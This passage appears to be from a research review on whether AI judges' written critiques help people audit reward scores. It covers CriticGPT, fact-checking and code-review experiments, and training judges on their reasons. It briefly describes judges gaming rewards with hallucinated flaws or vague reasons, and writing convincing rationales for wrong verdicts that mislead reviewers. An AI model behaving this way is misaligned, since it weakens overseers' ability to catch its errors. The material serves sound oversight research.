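Similar models score much better on the same dataset under a different measure. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3-Pro combine the experts' comments into one reference explanation, then check whether a judge's critique identified the decisive factors in it. Spurious correctness, the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose critiques fail this check, was 11.7% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. This is compatible with a rationale consistency of about 0.4, because a judge can name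 the decisive flaw and miss most of the others. A reviewer who wants to know whether a verdict is right probably needs the decisive flaw more than a complete list of flaws.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also separates core points from nitpicks. By its measure, flawed critiques accompanied correct verdicts in 26% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. In one example, a model compared two explanations of the French Revolution, rated both factually correct, and chose the right one for its structure. The human critic had preferred it because the other contained historical errors. Someone who read the model's critique would approve the verdict but wrongly believe that the rejected answer was factually correct.

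### When a mismatch is not a mistake

Two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons, so a critique that doesn't match the human list may still be right. Another example from Wang and colleagues shows how a valid point can be left off that list. A user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised him. GPT-5 matched all three human points about the losing answer, and added that the answer had brought up Geoffrey Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd, another of Thatcher's ministers. This extra point matched nothing on the list. One of the human experts had remarked that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but the splitting step discarded the remark as extraneous.

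Lai and colleagues acknowledge this objection but think it matters little in practice. Strong models rarely fail the check, and the researchers take this as a sign that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. But strong models might also pass because they reason like Gemini, which wrote the reference explanations and did the checking. Gemini's own critiques had the lowest failure rate, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3.

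Two of their three datasets had no written human reasons, so the researchers told Gemini which answer people had preferred and asked it to explain why. On PPE-Preference, one of these two datasets, Gemini's own verdicts agreed with the human label only 62.7% of the time. For more than a third of the pairs, Gemini therefore wrote a reference explanation for a verdict it did not reach when it judged the pair itself. People checked the matching step on 53 examples and mostly agreed with Gemini, but they did not check the reference explanations.

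Mismatches do seem somewhat informative in aggregate. Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B's reasons failed the check on 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B's on 40%. The researchers then used each to train the same small language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

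Across a handful of reward models, the share of cases with both a correct verdict and matching reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained model's later performance, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.22 to 0.38. These figures are rough because there were so few models, and the researchers trained several of them. They do suggest that poor reasons are a warning sign about a reward model as a whole, which is useful to a developer choosing between two of them. They are much less useful to a reviewer looking at one critique, because they don't show which of the reward model's verdicts are wrong.

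### Training judges on their reasons

Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The model had apparently stopped checking the answers closely, since vaguer reasons received the same reward. The effect may not hold for every model. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, verdict-only training increased the mismatches of a 14-billion-parameter model on all three datasets, but for an 8-billion-parameter model the changes were small and went in both directions.

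The obvious remedy is to reward the reasons as well. Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards,

R = R_reasons × R_verdict,

where R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and R_reasons is higher when the judge matches more human points and places them near the top of its list. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3, and verdicts on two other benchmarks became more accurate too. On creative writing, which was not in the training data, it reached only 0.25, barely above where it started. There the method mainly prevented the decline. Rewarding reasons without verdicts failed, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

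*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a bonus for a correct verdict when the critique's core points overlap sufficiently with the human ones. It scores the overlap with F1, which combines precision and recall, because rewarding recall alone tended to invite gaming. *EnGRICH* breaks the comparison down further. One model writes a list of key points that a good critique should cover, having learned to do so from human critiques. A second marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m, u and e as the respective counts, the critique's score is

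2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that gets three of four points right scores 6/7 (0.86) if it omits the fourth and 6/8 (0.75) if it misstates it, so an error lowers the score more than an omission does. But the score covers only the listed points, so a critique isn't penalized for inventing a flaw unrelated to any of them.

In one of the paper's comparisons, 17% of correct verdicts had unreliable critiques after this training, compared with 26% when the researchers removed the reward for reasons. The critiques were about as long as those from other training methods, so the improvement did not come from listing more points. Other language models also improved answers in mathematics, code and general assistance more when they revised them with EnGRICH's critiques. This is good evidence that the critiques contain usable information, although a model revising an answer has a different task from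 a person checking a score.

All four methods withhold credit for good reasons when the verdict is wrong. There are sensible grounds for this. *EnGRICH* aims to stop models from collecting reward for reasons that have come apart from their verdicts, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques anyway. (That is partly built into the measure, since the human reasons argue for the other answer.)

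An auditor, though, cares about the wrong verdicts. Suppose a judge's critique mentions that an answer cites a repealed law, but the judge treats this as a minor slip and scores the answer too high. A reviewer who read the critique could catch that error quickly, yet these training schemes reward it no more than a critique that misses the law altogether. The headline figures from *R-Align* and *EnGRICH* on the quality of reasons likewise cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often a critique would help a reviewer when the reward is wrong.

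### Checking whether reported flaws exist

Instead of comparing a critique with a human list, a second model can check the critique's claims against the answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built this into a reward model for mathematical proofs. Their verifier writes an analysis that lists a proof's problems and ends in a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They first trained it with the reward

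R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is an expert's. They saw that this left a loophole. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap in its third step, so that the expert gives it 0. The verifier overlooks the gap, complains about an error in the fifth step that does not exist, and also gives 0. It earns the full reward for a hallucinated flaw.

To close the loophole, the researchers had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses and trained a "meta-verifier" on those ratings. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, also 0, 0.5 or 1, becomes another factor in the reward:

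R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format only checks that the output has the required layout. The analysis that blamed the fifth step now gets R_meta = 0 and so receives no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured that improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it.

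Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one. Saunders and colleagues hoped this same asymmetry would help human reviewers. The difference may be smaller outside mathematics. In a test on 49 critiques of general answers, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* asked language models to decide directly whether each critique was correct. Gemini-2.5-Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5-mini 49% and GPT-4o-mini 27%, so the two smaller models did no better than guessing. When the same models instead compared the critique's core points with a human's, accuracy rose to 92%, 86% and 73%. The sample is small, and these models had no special training for the task.

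Meta-verification also doesn't catch problems that an analysis leaves out. The meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no problems, even if the proof contains obvious errors. During training, R_score makes up for this, because a verifier that gives a worthless proof a score of 1 gets no reward. But R_score requires an expert's score for the proof, which an auditor doesn't have for a new answer. A verifier can also find one minor slip, miss a second, and still get the full reward for giving the correct score of 0.5.

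For new proofs without expert scores, Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times and label a proof correct only if the meta-verifier confirms none of the problems it reports. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. Running the verifier repeatedly makes a missed flaw less likely, an advantage that a reviewer reading a single critique does not have.

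## Whether reviewers with critiques find more errors than reviewers without help

Even a critique that names real flaws helps an audit only if people catch more errors with it than they would alone. Two OpenAI experiments, published in 2022 and 2024, set the pattern for testing this. One group reviews answers with model-written critiques, and another reviews the same answers without help.

### Flaws in summaries

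Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to list the flaws in summaries, each of which answered a question about a long passage. In half of the conditions, the labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the researchers' best model, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each one to be. They could click a button to copy a critique into their list, then edit it.

The summaries came from three sources: the model that wrote the critiques, a person doing the task honestly, and the same person writing a misleading summary with a hard-to-detect flaw. Labelers reviewed summaries from each source with and without critiques, with a different labeler for each of the six conditions.

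Labelers with critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers without them, and found more in all three kinds of summary. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and the average rating of these summaries on a seven-point scale fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws.

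A longer list is weak evidence that labelers found more errors, because they may have copied any critique that sounded plausible. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The misleading summaries allowed a better check, because their writers knew which flaw they had planted. The writers read the labelers' lists, looked for that flaw, and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid.

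| Misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Labelers' critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labelers found the planted flaw 18 percentage points more often with help than without. This difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, although its size is uncertain. The share of valid critiques stayed close to 73%, which suggests that labelers did not simply accept suggestions, since that should have lowered the share considerably. But they also listed more critiques with help, and the figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

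The set-up favoured the critiques in some ways. The researchers chose long passages to see a larger effect, and told labelers to read only as much as they needed. A reviewer who had read the whole passage might gain less from the critiques. The number of critiques also mattered. In an earlier trial, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. A critique-then-score reward model usually writes one critique per score, though it may contain several points.

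Saunders and colleagues first tried a task in which labelers picked the better of two answers, as a pairwise reward model does. They took the combined judgement of five unaided people as the truth. Critiques written by people made individual labelers significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been noise. The researchers dropped this design because it needed much more labelling. Their well-known positive result comes from a different task, listing flaws.

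### Bugs in code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test with CriticGPT and contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. In the assisted condition, the form for their critique already contained CriticGPT's. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

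Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors who started from nothing, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's alone. They also deleted enough false claims to bring the rate of hallucinated flaws below CriticGPT's, though not as low as that of unaided people. On this evidence, people who have the draft find few additional bugs and contribute mainly by removing false ones. That would still help an auditor check whether a low score is fair.

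OpenAI's announcement of this work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), states that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure measures preference, not accuracy. When a second contractor compared two critiques of code with naturally occurring bugs, they preferred the one written with CriticGPT's help about 60% of the time. Critiques written by CriticGPT alone did about as well.

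McAleese and colleagues thought the unaided contractors missed so much mainly because they made fewer comments than they did with help. They ranked gaps in knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. A critique can supply missing knowledge about a library, but if the main problem is that people stop looking too early, a simple prompt to keep looking might recover part of the gain from critiques.

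Critiques gave no significant help in the team's test with pairs of programs, which had a stricter set-up. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a competition problem, with one critique of each, and they could not run the code. The researchers suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled many solutions to get pairs that people found hard to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at each. The comparison task in the 2022 study also required a choice between answers, and in both cases model-written critiques had little or no measurable effect. Both critics are now old, so a current model might do better.

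### Answers once rated flawless

A small part of the same paper comes closest to a reward audit. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them not about code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". Where CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated answers similarly poorly 6% of the time.

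This resembles an audit because the reviewer starts from an existing rating that may be too high. The 24% refers to answers that CriticGPT had picked out, while the 6% refers to answers rated "flawless" in general, so comparing them doesn't show that critiques quadruple the number of errors people catch.

Suppose a second contractor, working without help, would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If CriticGPT reports problems in 250 answers, including all 60, then contractors would mark down 24% of those 250 even without reading a critique. If CriticGPT instead picks answers no better than chance, unaided contractors would mark down 6% of its selection, and the other 18 points would come from reading the critiques. The truth is probably between these extremes, but the paper doesn't give the share of answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, so we can't work out where.

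Both effects would be valuable to a developer. But if a critic only picks out which answers need a second look, a model that outputs just a score could do the same.

A lower rating also isn't proof of an error. The paper describes no independent check of whether the reported problems were real, and OpenAI admits in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. The contractors with critiques were also deciding whether a complaint justified a lower rating, while those in the replication rated the answer from scratch. Still, the contractors with critiques did not substantially mark down the other 76% of the selected answers, so they were not accepting every complaint. A cleaner experiment would use only answers in which the critic reported a problem, have contractors review a random half with the critiques and the other half without, and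 have an expert decide which answers were faulty.

Even a clean version of the experiment would differ from an audit, because CriticGPT had not given the "flawless" rating and its critique did not have to justify it. A reward model that scores an answer too high may leave the fault out of its own critique. The experiment therefore more strongly supports having a second model criticise highly scored answers than reading the critiques that came with the scores.

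### When the critic misses things too

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, but an experiment with a weaker critic gave a different result. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 problems in 12 short programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. They then analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, done with no help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but told the developers that they were automated.

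The median review found half of the planted problems, with or without GPT-4's help. GPT-4's own reviews had covered 42% of them on average. Had the developers searched as well as they did unaided, and had their misses been unrelated to GPT-4's, they should have ended up with roughly

1 − (1 − 0.50)(1 − 0.42) = 0.71

of the problems. Instead, they added little to what GPT-4 had already found. They kept 89% of the issues it reported, and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. The 24 unaided reviews covered 484 different lines between them, and the 24 with GPT-4's help covered 371.

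Assisted reviews reported an average of 11.8 issues, compared with 7.7 in unassisted reviews, but many of the extra issues were trivial. Two outside developers rated severity on a three-point scale, giving the additional issues that GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6 and the planted ones 2.2. One planted bug that GPT-4 missed made a program convert numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

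With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect. The best estimate is that GPT-4's help did not change a developer's odds of finding a planted problem, but the margin of error ranges from about halving those odds to about doubling them. Developers who had the complete list usually reported everything on it.

The results of Tufano and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues are consistent, though they seem to disagree about whether critiques help. In both experiments, people with a critic found roughly what the critic had found and not much else. That was a large improvement for contractors working with CriticGPT, but no improvement for developers working with GPT-4, which found fewer of the planted problems than they did. The 2022 results are similar. Assisted labelers copied about as many critiques as unaided labelers wrote, but their total was only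 about 50% higher, so they must have written about half as many of their own. Some of that drop is harmless, since labelers don't need to write down a flaw that is already on the list.

Newer critics find more bugs than GPT-4 did, which should raise the total number found. But if a judge gave a wrong score because it missed a flaw, a reviewer who checks only what the judge's critique mentions will miss the flaw too.

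Two later studies tried other kinds of help. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) had people judge a model's answers to exam questions and the model's critiques of such answers. On questions from the mathematics paper of China's college entrance exam, the model was right 46.09% of the time. People who assessed its answers were right 53.12% of the time, and people who assessed its critiques were right 56.25% of the time. These percentages would fit a sample of 128 judgements each. If so, assessing critiques produced only four more correct judgements than assessing answers.

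Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Besides the pre-filled subtasks described earlier, they tested a condition in which raters chose among up to three candidate answers from the model Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Three-person panels were right 61.7% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. In one task, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. On detailed unsafe plans, unaided panels were right 89.7% of the time, panels with candidate answers 81.2%, and panels with pre-filled subtasks 84.9%. Both kinds of help made panels better at recognising safe plans, so people became less likely to call a plan unsafe, whether or not it was.

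This comparison is also observational, and a rationale for an answer is not a critique. But a rationale may resemble the critique a reward model produces when it approves an answer more closely than CriticGPT's output does, because both argue that a particular verdict is right, whereas CriticGPT was meant to look for faults.

### Critiques in everyday code review

By 2025, AI critiques had become routine in software companies, where a reviewer normally checks each pull request (a proposed code change) before it is merged. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CriticGPT that can search the whole codebase and run programs. It reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80%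 of reactions to the comments are positive. It comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes on its own, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives similar figures for a system that uses several agents. The share of the company's pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The system flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. Anthropic describes this kind of failure as easy to miss when reading the change but obvious once pointed out, and critiques are meant to help reviewers catch such errors.

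Both reports are encouraging, but they come from companies describing their own products, and neither includes a control group. The rise from 16% to 54% is an almost automatic result of adding a reviewer that comments on most large changes. It doesn't show how many of the bugs people would have found anyway, or how many remain. Trębacz and colleagues mention that fewer changes now need a bug fix later, which would be better evidence, but they give no numbers.

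An engineer's reaction is also an imperfect test of whether a comment was right. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which has the same title as the post, Trębacz recalls dismissing some of the reviewer's comments on her own code and realising they were correct only after an hour of investigation. She says even very experienced engineers hired to evaluate the comments found it hard to judge them on code they had not written. Someone auditing a reward nearly always has the same difficulty, because they rarely wrote the code under review.

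Outside these two companies, the results are more mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites two earlier studies, in which developers resolved 40% of an automated reviewer's comments at Google and 73.8% elsewhere. The systems differ, and adopting a suggestion is not the same as resolving a comment, so the range reflects the different measures more than any trend. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, whose most common complaint was that AI comments missed some important issues. Of those surveyed, 54% reported that this happened at least half the time, and 53% found the comments too wordy or complex that often.

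The OpenAI post also gives a reason not to apply its figures to reward models. Its authors want the deployed reviewer to make a comment only if the expected benefit outweighs the cost, that is, when

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

is positive. C_saved is the harm avoided by fixing a real bug, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage done by a wrong one. Take a comment that is 60% likely to be right and costs 10 units to check, with 15 units of damage if it is wrong. If the bug would cost 60 units, the comment is worth 36 − 10 − 6 = 20. If it would cost only 5, the result is 3 − 10 − 6 = −13, and the reviewer should keep quiet.

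Trębacz and colleagues want the automated checks used as a reward in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms. A reward model built that way would hallucinate more flaws than the reviewer that OpenAI's engineers see, so people reading its critiques would have more false claims to reject. The deployment figures come from a critic that its developers tuned for human readers.

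### No help is not the same as a bare score

In all the controlled experiments above, the comparison group had no help. None included a group that saw only a score, which is what an auditor would have if the reward model wrote no critiques. A low score suggests that something is wrong and worth a longer look. A critique does this too, but it also describes the problem, so a comparison with unaided reviewers measures both effects together.

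In the 2022 experiment, the model had to write critiques even for a perfect summary, so the presence of critiques alone didn't warn labelers of a flaw. But labelers also saw a helpfulness score beside each critique, and a high score may have suggested that there was a real flaw to find. To measure the effect of such a warning, the experiment could have included a third group of labelers who saw only the probability that a summary contained any flaw, which the model could also estimate. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with critiques. The closer the third group came to 45%, the more of that gain could have come from the warning rather than from what the critiques said.

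The missing no-help group matters differently for overscored answers, because reviewers who see a high score may assume there is nothing to find and search less carefully than reviewers with no help. Adding a critique could then help them catch more errors than they would with the score alone, but still fewer than they would have caught with no help.

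## Reviewers shown a bare verdict compared with reviewers shown the reasons

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested nine ways of showing people an AI fact-checker's output, and one group saw only the verdict.

### The fact-checking experiment

Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and three trained fact-checkers had labelled each one. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

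The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence word for word, explained whether the evidence supported each claim, and then rated each claim and the whole sentence. It gave its reasons before its verdict, as a critique-then-score reward model does. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. They took the majority verdict of these and used the share that agreed with it as the judge's confidence.

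The judge was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. The comparison of displays focuses on 280 sentences for which the judge's confidence was 62% or less, because the researchers planned to send only such doubtful cases to people. The judge was correct on 60.5% of these.

Ten groups of about 72 crowd workers rated the sentences. One group had no help from the judge but could search the web. The others saw different parts of the judge's output, and one group saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The figures below are the shares of correct ratings for the main displays. Those marked "about" are estimates from the paper's averages and regression coefficients.

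| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Judge right | Judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | about 70% | about 80% | about 55% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, plus the judge's confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
| Two opposed write-ups | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

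(One figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, but only the 67.3% in its statistical appendix fits the other two columns.)

Evidence without reasoning or a verdict was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the judge was right and did no harm when the judge was wrong. The result is not very strong, because the researchers compared nine displays with the same baseline and this one reached only p = 0.023. When they repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate raters, evidence raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which could have been due to chance.

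Raters who saw the judge's evidence, reasoning and verdict did best when the judge was right and worst when it was wrong. Raters caught about six in ten of the judge's errors without help, but fewer than half when they saw all three. This drop was significant whether or not they also saw the judge's confidence. The drop was also significant for raters who saw only the verdict and confidence, but not for those who saw the verdict alone or the reasoning without a verdict.

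### What the reasons added to the verdict

The third and fourth rows of the table give the most important comparison for critiques. Adding evidence and reasoning to a bare verdict raised reviewers' accuracy by about 6 points when the judge was right and lowered it by about 10 when the judge was wrong. These differences are rough because the paper compares each display with giving reviewers no help, not with the bare verdict. Still, the estimated harm from the full write-up was at least twice the harm from the verdict alone, and a gap that large is probably not due to chance.

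Showing the verdict alone may also have done some harm. Its coefficient implies a drop of roughly 4 to 8 points on cases the judge got wrong, but the experiment was too small to distinguish this from no effect.

The way the researchers chose the write-ups may explain part of the damage. From the runs that agreed with the majority verdict, they displayed the one that a separate reward model scored highest, and they had trained that model on people's preferences between write-ups. When the majority was wrong, raters therefore read the highest-scoring argument for the wrong verdict. And since the judge's confidence on these sentences was 62% or less, at least 38% of the valid runs had reached the opposite verdict. Raters saw nothing of those runs unless they were in the group with two opposed write-ups. That group did not over-rely on the judge, but it gained nothing when the judge was right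 either. (An averaged reward shown with only one of its critiques would hide disagreement in the same way.)

Neither warnings nor a bonus prevented the over-reliance. The display was labelled "experimental", and the researchers told raters in several places that it could mislead them. In the repeat with a bonus, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those without help caught 67.1% of the judge's errors, up from 61.4%, but those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict caught only about 40%.

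Reviewers also cannot count on the reasons to contradict a wrong verdict. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on pairs of answers in seven languages and found that judges can write rationales that fit their own verdicts even when people preferred the other answer.

### When average accuracy rises and the audit gets worse

An illustrative example shows what these rates would mean for an audit. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 sentences and gets 900 right, and that reviewers behave as they did in the experiment. (The rates come from sentences the judge was unsure about, so they would probably differ on a more ordinary mix.)

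| What reviewers see | Correct verdicts they agree with, of 900 | Errors they catch, of 100 | Right overall, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 642 | 62 | 704 |
| Verdict alone | 720 | 55 | 775 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 774 | 45 | 819 |
| Search results and evidence | 714 | 64 | 778 |

The full write-up raises reviewers' overall accuracy from 70% to 82%, the highest in the table. But reviewers who see it catch the fewest errors, 17 fewer than without help and 10 fewer than with the verdict alone. The judge by itself is right 900 times and wrong 100 times, which makes it more accurate than the reviewers, so they are useful only for finding its errors.

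This would happen with almost any judge that is good enough to use. If the judge is right with probability p, the full write-up changes reviewers' overall accuracy by

p(0.86 − 0.713) − (1 − p)(0.615 − 0.45) = 0.147p − 0.165(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is above about 0.53. The share of errors that reviewers catch falls by the same 16.5 points whatever p is. The more accurate the judge, the less those missed errors affect the average.

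In this example, if an expert rechecks every verdict that reviewers dispute, the full write-up nearly halves the expert's work. Reviewers without help dispute 320 verdicts, of which 62 (19%) are real errors. With the full write-up, they dispute 171, of which 45 (26%) are real errors. A team short of experts might accept the missed errors in return for less rechecking. But reviewers who see only search results and evidence dispute 250 verdicts, of which 64 (26%) are real errors, so they catch 19 more errors than reviewers with the full write-up, at nearly the same rate.

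In the actual study, too, raters with help were more accurate than raters without it over all 1,918 sentences, but less accurate than the judge. The breakdown by right and wrong verdicts covers only the 280 doubtful sentences, which contain about 110 of the judge's roughly 236 errors. The judge was more confident in the remaining errors, which make up more than half of the total. These errors are particularly dangerous in a reward because a developer who reviews only low-confidence scores will never see them. A reviewer who did look at one would also read a critique that most of the judge's other runs agreed with.

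### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues ran another wave with raters from the same pool, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% in the earlier wave. Showing them search results and evidence no longer made a significant difference, nor did showing them the evidence, reasoning and verdict without the judge's confidence. The full display, which included the confidence, now lowered overall accuracy to 70.0%.

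This is what we would expect if the judge had mostly been doing work that practised raters can do themselves. A skilled reviewer has less to gain when the judge is right and more to lose when it is wrong. But practice may not be the whole explanation, since weaker raters may have left the pool between waves. People could also take part in more than one group this time, so the groups were less separate than before.

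The later wave is probably the better guide to professional auditing, because a company is more likely to give that job to experienced people than to newcomers. It suggests that the same explanation can help new reviewers and hinder good ones, so a test on newcomers may not show how a critique will affect the staff who use it.

In some respects the DeepMind study is close to a reward audit. The judge evaluated another model's text, giving its reasons before its verdict, and the raters in effect decided whether that verdict was right. But they labelled single sentences as accurate or inaccurate, while a reward usually covers a whole answer and several qualities at once. A reviewer may agree with every criticism and still not know whether the answer deserves 6 or 8 out of 10. The researchers also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, although in an audit it is useful for a reviewer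 who doubts a bad verdict to pass it to a colleague.

The judge is also an old model. A current one would make fewer errors on these sentences, but we can't tell from the experiment whether people would find its remaining errors easier or harder to recognise.

### A case where reasons helped

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a different pattern on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They randomly assigned 80 students to four groups of 20. One group saw only ChatGPT-5's answer. The other three saw the answer with the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation, or the probability the model gave to each option. The researchers gave everyone the same ten questions, six that the model had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly.

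| What students saw | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Chose the correct answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, the explanation helped students both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. In the DeepMind experiment, no display that included a verdict did both. One plausible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check the passage and see where the explanation misreads the argument. A fact-checker who reads a false claim about the world has to look elsewhere for evidence against it.

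The result needs confirming, though. With 20 students and four wrong answers, each percentage in the middle column is based on only 80 choices, so the gain from 27.5% to 47.5% is 16 choices. These choices all concern the same four explanations, and one or two explanations with obvious mistakes could have produced much of the difference. The paper also reports the same test statistic for this measure as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error. No group worked without the model, so we can't tell whether students with the explanation corrected more errors than they would have avoided alone.

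Cohen and colleagues saw no such benefit on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

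A larger puzzle study compared separate groups of 20 students. Those given a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group that saw the AI's answers, while those shown its probabilities corrected 37.5%. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance. A written description of a spatial pattern is hard to check against the picture, and some of the AI's explanations may have been poor.

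To "recover" from an error in these studies, a student had to find the correct option, whereas an auditor only has to notice that the judge's verdict is wrong. The students may have doubted more of the AI's answers than they corrected.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

If reasons help on some tasks and mislead on others, developers need a way to measure which they are doing. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score that they call balanced verifiability. A reader first judges whether an answer is correct from the answer alone, and then a reader judges it with the model's justification. This gives four kinds of case, and for each the researchers calculate the share of correct judgements made with the justification:

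- v_FP: the answer is wrong, and the reader accepted it without the justification.
- v_TN: the answer is wrong, and the reader rejected it without the justification.
- v_FN: the answer is right, and the reader rejected it without the justification.
- v_TP: the answer is right, and the reader accepted it without the justification.

Balanced verifiability is their plain average:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP).

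A reader who accepts everything the model writes scores 0 on v_FP and v_TN and 1 on the other two. Their v_bal is therefore 0.5, no better than guessing, however accurate the model is. Using v_bal removes the distortion in the 1,000-verdict example, where the judge's many correct verdicts hid the errors that reviewers missed.

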